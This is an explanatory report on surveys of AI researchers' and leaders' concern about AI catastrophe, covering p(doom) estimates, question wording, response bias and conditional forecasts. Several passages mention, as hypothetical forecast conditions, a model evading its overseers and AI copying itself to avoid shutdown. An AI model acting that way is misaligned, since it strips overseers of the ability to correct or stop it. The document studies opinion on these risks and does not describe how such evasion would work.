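# What Drives Expert and Leader Concern About AI: Capability Evidence, Media Attention or Expectations

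## What counts as concern, who was asked, and the three explanations

Since 2022 a growing number of surveys have asked AI researchers, forecasters, government officials and company executives how much advanced artificial intelligence worries them. The worries range from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. It is much less clear why people answer as they do. The three competing explanations are that they are responding to evidence of what AI systems can do, to media attention to AI risk, or to their own expectations about the future.

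The answers differ enormously, even among people who know the field well. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, calls any such figure a wild guess and thinks the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Neither man is short of information. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to take apart the arguments that both gave in long podcast interviews. The two agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They part over how fast capability will arrive and whether anyone could recover from a failure. (The study covers the reasons people give aloud, which need not be the reasons that moved them.)

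### Forms of concern

Surveys record concern about AI as a stated worry, but they differ in what they ask people to state. The best-known form is "P(doom)", the estimated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe of a stated size by a stated date. In public debate, people often leave out the size and the date. Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that time horizons and the conditions attached to estimates also vary.

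Careful surveys define the disaster they ask about, but their definitions differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counts as catastrophic, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asked about existential catastrophe by 2100. The same person could consistently give a high estimate in the first survey and a tiny one in the second.

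Even a well-defined probability combines evidence for an event, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die with three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. Going by the visible faces, you might put the chance of a star at one in three, but you know only that between one and four of the six faces have stars. Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it will not, and their ignorance. Answers of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 give a catastrophe probability of 25%. So do answers of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, because the ratio of evidence for and against is still one to three, but an expert who gives those answers has almost no evidence.

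AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group behind a long-running survey of AI researchers, defends asking for guesses anyway, because policy already rests on guesses about the future and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than unacknowledged ones. That is a good reason to collect the numbers, but it does not answer Lohn's complaint about how people read them. The complaint matters for any study of why concern changes, because if two experts both say 25%, the one who knows less should revise that estimate much more when new evidence comes in.

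Surveys can also rank worries without asking for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, then sorted the replies into 51 categories. They object that probability questions treat researchers as having privileged access to the future and hide the diversity of their views. But asking for only one worry can miss other serious ones. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% may still write "misinformation" because it is happening now, and their worry about extinction then goes uncounted. A worry can also fall in the ranking because another overtook it, even if nobody has become less worried about it.

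A policy preference is support for slowing, restricting or stopping AI development. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ran from "never" to "as fast as possible". Answers to this question can reflect more than fear of disaster. Someone may want a slowdown to protect jobs, and someone who assigns a high probability to catastrophe may oppose a slowdown because they expect less careful rivals to carry on.

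Surveys seldom ask how much risk people would accept. Two people who both put the risk at 5% still disagree sharply if one would accept it for the sake of cures and wealth and the other would refuse even a 0.1% risk. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey that came close, of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. It asked whether to put an "acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, without specifying how much risk is acceptable.

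### Who was asked, and what they can see

Experts are people surveyed for their knowledge of AI or its effects: published researchers, safety researchers, staff at AI companies, and specialists in policy or economics. Leaders are people surveyed because they make decisions or advise those who do, such as officials, security practitioners, legislators' staff, and executives.

These people have access to different evidence about AI. Published researchers know the methods first-hand, but those outside the leading companies mostly see new systems only when the public does. Company staff can see unreleased models and internal test results. Safety researchers study failures, so they know in detail what goes wrong but may overestimate how often it does. Economists and policy specialists can observe adoption, employment and law, but rely on others for much of what they know about capability. Most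 leaders similarly rely on briefings, news and their own organisation's experience with AI. Executives of AI companies have inside information, but they also have a commercial interest in selling their products.

Many surveys also include superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They work largely from public material. The tournaments were geopolitical, as Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains, so their record is better evidence of general judgement than of an understanding of AI.

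A group's level of concern also depends on who joins and who leaves. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that the category "AI safety leaders" selects for high concern. Few people build a career on preventing something they think is imaginary. This selection effect can also run the other way, for instance in a company whose most worried employees have resigned.

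### The three explanations

If capability evidence drives concern, people worry more because AI systems can do more. The evidence includes benchmark results (scores on standard tests), evaluations of dangerous abilities, real incidents and first-hand use. Measured capability should then rise before concern does, and the people who see the results first should be the first to grow more concerned. This explanation is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to be making a mistake, but it is hard to reconcile with the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, who have access to the same results.

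If media attention drives concern, people's survey answers follow the amount and framing of news coverage and public debate, because heavily covered dangers come to mind more easily. More coverage does not necessarily raise concern, however. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reviews some research in which news coverage emphasizes AI's benefits and downplays its risks, and other research in which coverage presents AI as autonomous and beyond human control. This explanation fits the public and busy officials best, since researchers read the news too but have other sources.

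If expectations drive concern, concern depends less on what AI can do now than on what people think it will be able to do later, how soon, and with what consequences. A researcher can find today's chatbots harmless and still fear the machines of ten years from now. Harms that cannot be undone, such as extinction or permanent loss of human control, matter especially because waiting for proof risks acting too late. Expectations explain lasting differences between people more easily than a sudden change that many people share. For such a change, something must have shifted all those expectations at once, likely a capability result or a wave of news.

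### A sum with several terms

A little arithmetic shows where the explanations differ. Suppose that by some date AI will have reached one of several levels of capability, and call these cases c, defined so that exactly one of them comes true. The probability of a disaster D is

P(D) = Σ P(c) × P(D | c)

Here P(c) is the probability of case c, P(D | c) is the probability of disaster if that case comes about, and Σ means adding up over all the cases. With just two cases, in which a given capability arrives (A) or does not (not A), this becomes

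P(D) = P(A) × P(D | A) + P(not A) × P(D | not A)

Suppose someone thinks there is no danger unless the capability arrives. They give the capability a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it does, so their overall probability of catastrophe is 2%. An impressive new model might raise the first estimate to 60%, which would make the overall probability 6%. An incident in which a model evades its overseers might instead raise the second estimate to 30%, which would also make it 6%. Researchers who ask only for the overall probability cannot distinguish between these two changes.

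To reach 99.99%, Yampolskiy has to be almost sure both that the capability will come and that control will fail. LeCun can reach an estimate near zero by finding just one of these very unlikely. In the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, which is an argument for a low P(D | A).

A probability is not yet a worry. In the classic account, perceived risk is likelihood multiplied by the importance of the consequences. Later work treats dread as a separate dimension, and *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread intensely and consider fairly unlikely. As rough bookkeeping:

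W = a × P(D) × L

W is how much a person worries, L is how bad and how permanent they think the disaster would be, and a is how much the subject is on their mind. The formula is just a way to keep track of what might be changing, and the multiplication isn't meant literally. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* describes some theories that separate fear from judgements of severity and likelihood, and others that reduce risk judgement to likelihood alone.

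Capability evidence mainly changes P(c), though incidents and safety tests can also change P(D | c). Media attention changes a. In a stronger version of the media explanation, it also inflates P(D), because people tend to judge vivid, easily remembered events more probable. Expectations consist of P(c) for later dates together with P(D | c), and the fear of irreversible outcomes belongs in L. The evidence and expectations explanations therefore both involve P(c) but differ on what changes it. Under the evidence explanation, P(c) follows measured results, whereas under the expectations explanation it depends on a person's prior picture of where the technology leads, so it can stay the same despite a run of new results or change without any.

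The forms of concern also depend on different terms. In principle, a catastrophe probability should not depend on a or L, whereas a ranking of worries depends on every term. A burst of coverage could therefore reorder the rankings without changing the probabilities.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Capability evidence, media attention and expectations usually change together. When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people saw a new capability, the press covered it heavily, and expectations of what would follow shifted, all within weeks. Comparing a survey from before the release with one from after it shows only the combined effect of these changes, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. This problem is called confounding.

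The causes also influence one another. Many leaders learn about new capabilities from the news, so some of what looks like a media effect is a response to capability evidence. Concern can also produce coverage, as it did in September 2026 when researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity. Axios explained that such warnings were reaching the mainstream as AI became more powerful and more embedded in people's lives, which does not separate capability from everyday exposure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that the world underlying the estimates had changed dramatically in a year.

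The three explanations can be distinguished only when their causes occur separately. Useful cases would be a capability result that the press ignored, a surge of coverage that no new capability prompted, or a group that saw results months before everyone else.

### Four research designs

A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a new sample each time. The main example is the AI Impacts survey, which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical wording. This design can show that opinion in a field has moved, but not that any individual changed their mind, because the sample may have changed instead. In 2023, for example, AI Impacts went from inviting authors at two publication venues to six. Waves a year apart are also little help in working out which of two events in the same month mattered. Publication dates can also mislead. O'Donovan and colleagues published in March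 2026, but their respondents answered in June and July 2024.

A panel survey questions the same people more than once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, asked 1,858 UK residents about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, to see whether the pandemic would displace an older worry. For AI, the main panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025 with more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and members of the public. As long as not too many people drop out, a change in a panel's answers can't be explained by a change in who answered. Confounding remains a problem, because all the members are exposed to the same news and AI releases.

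Randomised experiments deal with confounding directly. Field had a computer randomly assign each expert one of four short readings, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and measured agreement with nine statements before and after. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the readings. But reading a passage for a few minutes is a poor substitute for seeing a year of headlines or working with a new model for a month, and splitting 111 people four ways leaves fewer than thirty per group. AI Impacts instead randomly assigns respondents different wordings of a question to see whether the wording changes their answers. A before-and-after comparison without random assignment is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) usefully separates probability,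 confidence and global priority, but its respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

In a conditional forecast, respondents estimate the terms of the sum separately. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then asked respondents how likely each was and what would happen to the US economy in each case. The answers give P(c) and the consequences given c, and respondents were also asked about policy preferences. The outcomes studied are growth, employment and wealth inequality, but the same format would work for disasters. The weakness is that respondents have never seen the world they are asked about, and people may be bad at predicting how they would react to it.

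In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in which participants forecast how their own beliefs would change depending on future events. Over eight weeks, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk looked for questions whose answers would most change their risk estimates for 2100. Most of the questions were due for an answer by 2030. One was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such forecasts are much more useful if researchers return to the same people once the answers are known and compare how much their estimates changed with how much they had said they would.

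## How worried AI researchers say they are, and how the question changes the answer

The results of two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other, but both can be true, mostly because the surveyors asked different questions. In one survey, roughly half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In the other, respondents were asked what one thing worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster).

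### Four ways to ask about extinction

In October 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, contacting everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those contacted.

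Nearly all of them answered two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The second question asked directly for the probability of a disaster, and each respondent received one of three versions at random.

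| What respondents estimated (2023) | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

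News reports often shortened this to a 5% chance of extinction, but the direct questions also covered permanent disempowerment. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in the AI Impacts FAQ that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind.

Some of the differences in the table are hard to justify logically. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave slightly higher answers, though with groups of this size, chance alone could produce a four-point gap. Similarly, assuming that very powerful AI arrives should make the danger look greater, but respondents gave lower answers to the question with that assumption. Perhaps dividing 100% among five outcomes made them leave more room for the good ones.

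The medians exaggerate these differences. Respondents favour round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them answer 10% or more. The share giving at least 10% was four points higher for the loss-of-control version of the question than for the general version, but the median was twice as high.

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts also asked 671 of the respondents about other people's concerns over future AI risks, and 55% attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

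### A newer wave, and a median that doubled

AI Impacts repeated its 2023 survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The following figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients responded. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

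Across all three direct versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The equivalent share for 2023, weighting the three versions by their numbers of respondents, was about 47%. The increase is larger than sampling error would easily produce, but far less than a doubling. The response rate also fell by a third, so some of the increase may come from a change in who replied.

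Support for slower AI progress hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts asks what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 39% a faster one. In 2024, each group made up 34%, though the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

Neither wave provides much information about researchers at the leading AI companies. These companies publish less and less at the six venues, so AI Impacts thinks their staff are probably underrepresented.

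### What one thing most worries you?

The University College London survey differed in its population as well as its question. O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of people who had posted AI-related papers between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before formal publication. The list included AI specialists, scientists who apply AI in other fields, and social scientists who study it. The team emailed 99,516 of them in summer 2024, offered no payment, and received 4,260 usable responses. Of these, 3,718 included an answer to the open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

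The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk (3.4%) ranked below hype, bias and privacy. Most respondents seemed fairly comfortable with AI, as 87% thought its benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

The 3.4% figure depends on how the researchers sorted the replies. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes coding thousands of them by hand after automated methods worked poorly, and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control, was a separate category (4.0%). Other separate categories were advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). The researchers put the reply "AGI is approaching but we are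 not ready in terms of safety" under safety. AI Impacts, by contrast, counts severe and permanent disempowerment together with extinction.

These five categories add up to 12%. The true share must be lower, because one reply could receive up to three codes and some replies concerned more ordinary failures of control. But a researcher who most feared a terrorist using AI to design a virus would probably have been counted under malicious use. Karanam notes that few who mentioned misuse gave specific examples, so nobody can tell how many had a catastrophe in mind. Karanam also concedes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. Even on the most generous count, most researchers named a different concern.

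### How both results can be true

A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance can still name fraud or another present-day misuse as their greatest worry. If everyone answered this way, AI Impacts would find a median extinction probability of 10%, and University College London would find nobody who named existential risk.

There is good evidence that many researchers do think this way. AI Impacts also asked its respondents how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In the 2024 wave, Portfolio reports, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. So misinformation worried more people than runaway AI did in the same survey that had the 10% median. O'Donovan and colleagues found much the same.

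The two answers are compatible, but the combination is a little uncomfortable, because multiplying probability by harm makes a 10% chance of extinction far worse than a certain increase in fraud. Someone who gives the 10% and then names fraud might be thinking only of the near future, or might worry more about things they can see or do something about. They might also not hold the 10% very firmly. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, so many were probably producing a number on the spot. The numbers aren't necessarily too high, though, since respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

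### The Cybernews survey of October 2026

A more recent but much smaller survey by the news outlet Cybernews found both patterns in a single group. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, it questioned 103 researchers online who had all published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more, according to *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, an article in the French business magazine Alliancy. Yet when asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse and 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption.

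The Romanian technology site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that only 20.4% chose misaligned AI. That is still five times the share University College London recorded under alignment and control. Some of the difference may be a real change over two eventful years. But a short list of broad dangers will give each one a larger share than 51 narrow categories would, and it reminds people of dangers they might not have thought to write down.

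The survey also found more support for restraint than AI Impacts had. Playtech reports that 39.2% favoured slowing the development of the most advanced AI and another 15.7% favoured a temporary pause, about 55% in total. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so the true figure could easily be under half. That margin assumes a random sample, but neither article gives a response rate or explains how Cybernews found its participants, and people who are worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts also asked a different question, which covered all AI progress, and told respondents to assume that any change of pace would affect every project equally.

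Cybernews ran the survey a few weeks after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned with a warning about human extinction. Without an earlier Cybernews survey for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much the publicity affected the answers.

### Do the questions create the concern?

The AI Impacts survey has attracted criticism for years, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected several objections to the 2023 wave. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the perspective of people who already feared extinction, and he objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The second objection applies to the question with five outcomes but not to the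 three direct versions, which produced the higher numbers.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that respondents had to speculate about extinction without being told how or when it would happen, or what the AI would be capable of. The question did omit these details. One respondent may picture an AI that escapes its makers and another people gradually handing decisions over to machines, and the median combines their answers. Naming a mechanism might not lower the estimates, however. The version of the question about losing control comes closest to naming one, and it drew the highest answers.

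Grace replied that it matters whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Many people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about it, and even rough guesses show that this was wrong. Grace also points out in the FAQ that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction in the survey.

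Another possibility is that people who write 5% mean something far smaller. In a 2023 experiment, Karger and colleagues showed members of the public examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower than estimates given in the usual way. Grace answers that someone who had a tiny probability in mind but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that the many answers of 10% and above are unlikely to all be mistakes of this kind. That seems right for people who misreport a probability they already have in mind. But if the effect is real, some people have no settled probability in mind until the format of the question suggests one. Grace knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and AI researchers are more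 used to numbers than most people, so the experiment would be well worth repeating with them.

### Who didn't answer

Few researchers gave up when they reached the questions about extinction, though some critics suspected that unconcerned ones had. According to AI Impacts' records, about 95% of the people who answered anything in the 2023 survey reached the end, and the average question got an answer from 96% of those who saw it. Grace calculated that the median answer about extinction would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question was less worried than everyone who answered it.

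The 85% who never took part are a bigger problem. Grace's best argument is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so campaigners being drawn to the survey can't be the source of that figure. But people who find the subject silly may still have stayed away. Dietterich shows that some critics of the survey did, and about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any.

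A rough calculation suggests that people declining the survey because of their opinions could more easily change the 2024 median of 10% than the 2023 median of 5%. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that 10% of non-respondents might have declined for this reason, but doubts the figure is that high. Suppose it is, that all of these people would have answered zero, and that the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents. On the five-outcome question in 2023, the share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome would drop from 58% to 53%, which leaves the median at 5%. Lowering that median would take about one non-respondent in six. On the direct questions in 2024, the share giving at least 10% would drop from 51% to 46%, and the median would fall back below 10%.

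Response bias can also understate concern. In 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested to Scientific American that busy senior people ignore such invitations and leave the survey to junior ones, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes. It is harder to answer Mitchell's other objection, that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might well rank the dangers differently.

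### Before comparing two headline figures

The meaning of a survey result depends first on the disaster described in the question, including its size, its deadline and any conditions. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but the threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction. Conditions are especially easy to leave out when results are reported. Alliancy opens by reporting that nearly two-thirds of the Cybernews respondents found a major risk to humanity plausible within five years. According to Playtech, the question was about an AI system capable of improving itself. More than half of the respondents who found the danger plausible called it only "somewhat" plausible.

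The reported figure also depends on whether it is a median, a mean or the share of people above some threshold, so a headline could truthfully give the result of the 2024 AI Impacts wave as 10%, 18% or 51%. None of these figures shows how far apart the answers were. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

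Some experts prefer not to give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it. If a survey requires a percentage, people in this last group have to either skip the question or make up a number.

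Response rates also depend on which responses are counted. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for the University College London survey, while Grace puts it at 4% and contrasts it with 15% for AI Impacts. The 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, the 4% counts only the responses that the team analysed, and AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who entered any answer. If only people who finished are counted, the rates are about 5% for the University College London survey and 14% for AI Impacts. AI Impacts still did much better, but by less than Grace's comparison suggests.

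The date of the answers also matters. Portfolio's readers saw the 10% median in October 2026, after weeks of public warnings from AI company insiders, but the researchers surveyed had answered in December 2024.

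## The view that concern follows evidence of what AI can do

Most people who have become more worried about AI can name something it has recently learned to do. But people can also find reasons for a worry they already have, so it is stronger evidence that concern follows capability when experts say in advance which capabilities would worry them, and by how much. Researchers have collected such conditional forecasts about human-caused epidemics, automated AI research and the general pace of AI progress. In each case, experts expected more danger if AI turned out to be more capable.

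### A virology test that AI passed early

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The researchers then described 13 capabilities that AI language models might have by early 2026, and asked how each would change the estimate. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. If a model did that, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times as high. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the generalists answered much as the experts did.

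The experts had said they would be greatly worried if AI matched the virologists on the test, but most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then measured how well teams of virologists did on the test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. That was about five years earlier than the experts had expected.

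The effect of a result on concern depends on how surprising it is as well as on what it shows. A consistent forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, can give AI at most a 20% chance of matching them, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. The experts' estimates therefore had room to rise fivefold only because they thought the result unlikely. Someone who had been sure that AI would pass the test would already have included the danger in their estimate, so the news should not change it. The evidence explanation thus predicts that concern will rise when a result is both relevant to the danger and better than people expected, rather than with every new benchmark record.

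Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* observes that top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In April and May 2026, for example, LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a measurement of just over three hours, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. If concern follows evidence, repeated surprises in the same direction should keep raising it, at least until forecasters learn to expect them.

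Precautions can reverse much of the increase. Williams and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median estimate was then 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. An expert who trusts the safeguards could therefore accept evidence that AI has a dangerous ability and remain fairly unconcerned.

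### What faster AI research would mean

If AI could do the work of AI researchers, progress might speed up dramatically. In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely this was and what would follow. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. METR measured progress by growth in "effective compute", the computing power developers would need to match a newer model using older methods. To count as a tripling, effective compute had to grow as much in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

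The experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%. METR then asked both groups to assume that AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed (20.5%), but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. A single capability result would thus remove most of the disagreement between the groups. Neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that each take about a day, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

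The two groups remained far apart on the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the relative gap stayed about the same. The experts generally took such an acceleration to imply AGI, and thought AGI would transform energy use. Many superforecasters doubted this, citing physical barriers and human intervention.

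A similar gap separated participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier adversarial collaboration, where the concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. This gap is a serious limit on the evidence explanation, because a result that everyone can see may bring people together on P(A), the chance that a capability arrives, while they still disagree a hundredfold about P(D | A), the chance of disaster if it does. Evidence of capability explains changes in a person's concern better than it explains their initial level of concern.

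METR describes the pilot's results as only suggestive. With eight experts, one unusual participant can noticeably change a median, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Some participants also seem to have understood the definition of acceleration differently.

### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP put a similar question to a much larger group. In the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Panellists gave one forecast for a world of slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers. They gave another for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from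 AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

| Probability of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid.

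The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters gave the highest estimate, although those in the earlier studies were much less worried than experts about extreme outcomes. New evidence that AI systems fail or help attackers could raise superforecasters' estimate of this kind of harm without changing their estimate of extinction.

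A small calculation shows how evidence about the pace of progress would change a person's overall concern. Suppose someone accepts the experts' medians for 2100, thinks that only the slow and rapid scenarios are possible, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Their total risk of catastrophe is

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%

Then a series of impressive results persuades them that rapid progress has a 40% chance:

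0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 2% = 5.2%

Doubling the chance of rapid progress has raised their total by less than half, because the slow world was never free of risk. Now suppose that better safeguards halve the risk in the rapid world, from 10% to 5%:

0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 2% = 3.2%

They are now less worried than when they started, even though they expect AI to advance faster. So a fall in concern during a period of rapid progress would not refute the evidence explanation, provided there was also good news about safety. Even if this person became certain of rapid progress, their estimate would be only 10%. To reach 50%, they would have to change their mind about what rapid progress leads to.

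The example leaves out LEAP's middle scenario, moderate progress. It also treats medians as if they were one person's beliefs. The expert with the median answer on the slow scenario may be well above or below the median on the rapid one, so a total calculated from the two medians may not match anybody's real estimate.

The gap between 2% and 10% may not be due to capability alone. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an election, where someone might correctly forecast a weak economy if the opposition wins, simply because a weak economy helps oppositions win. Similarly, a panellist asked to imagine rapid AI progress may also imagine the conditions that would produce it, such as fierce competition between companies and little regulation. Part of the extra risk would then come from those conditions. Rapid progress would still be a useful warning sign, but slowing it without changing the conditions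 might reduce the risk by less than the forecasts suggest.

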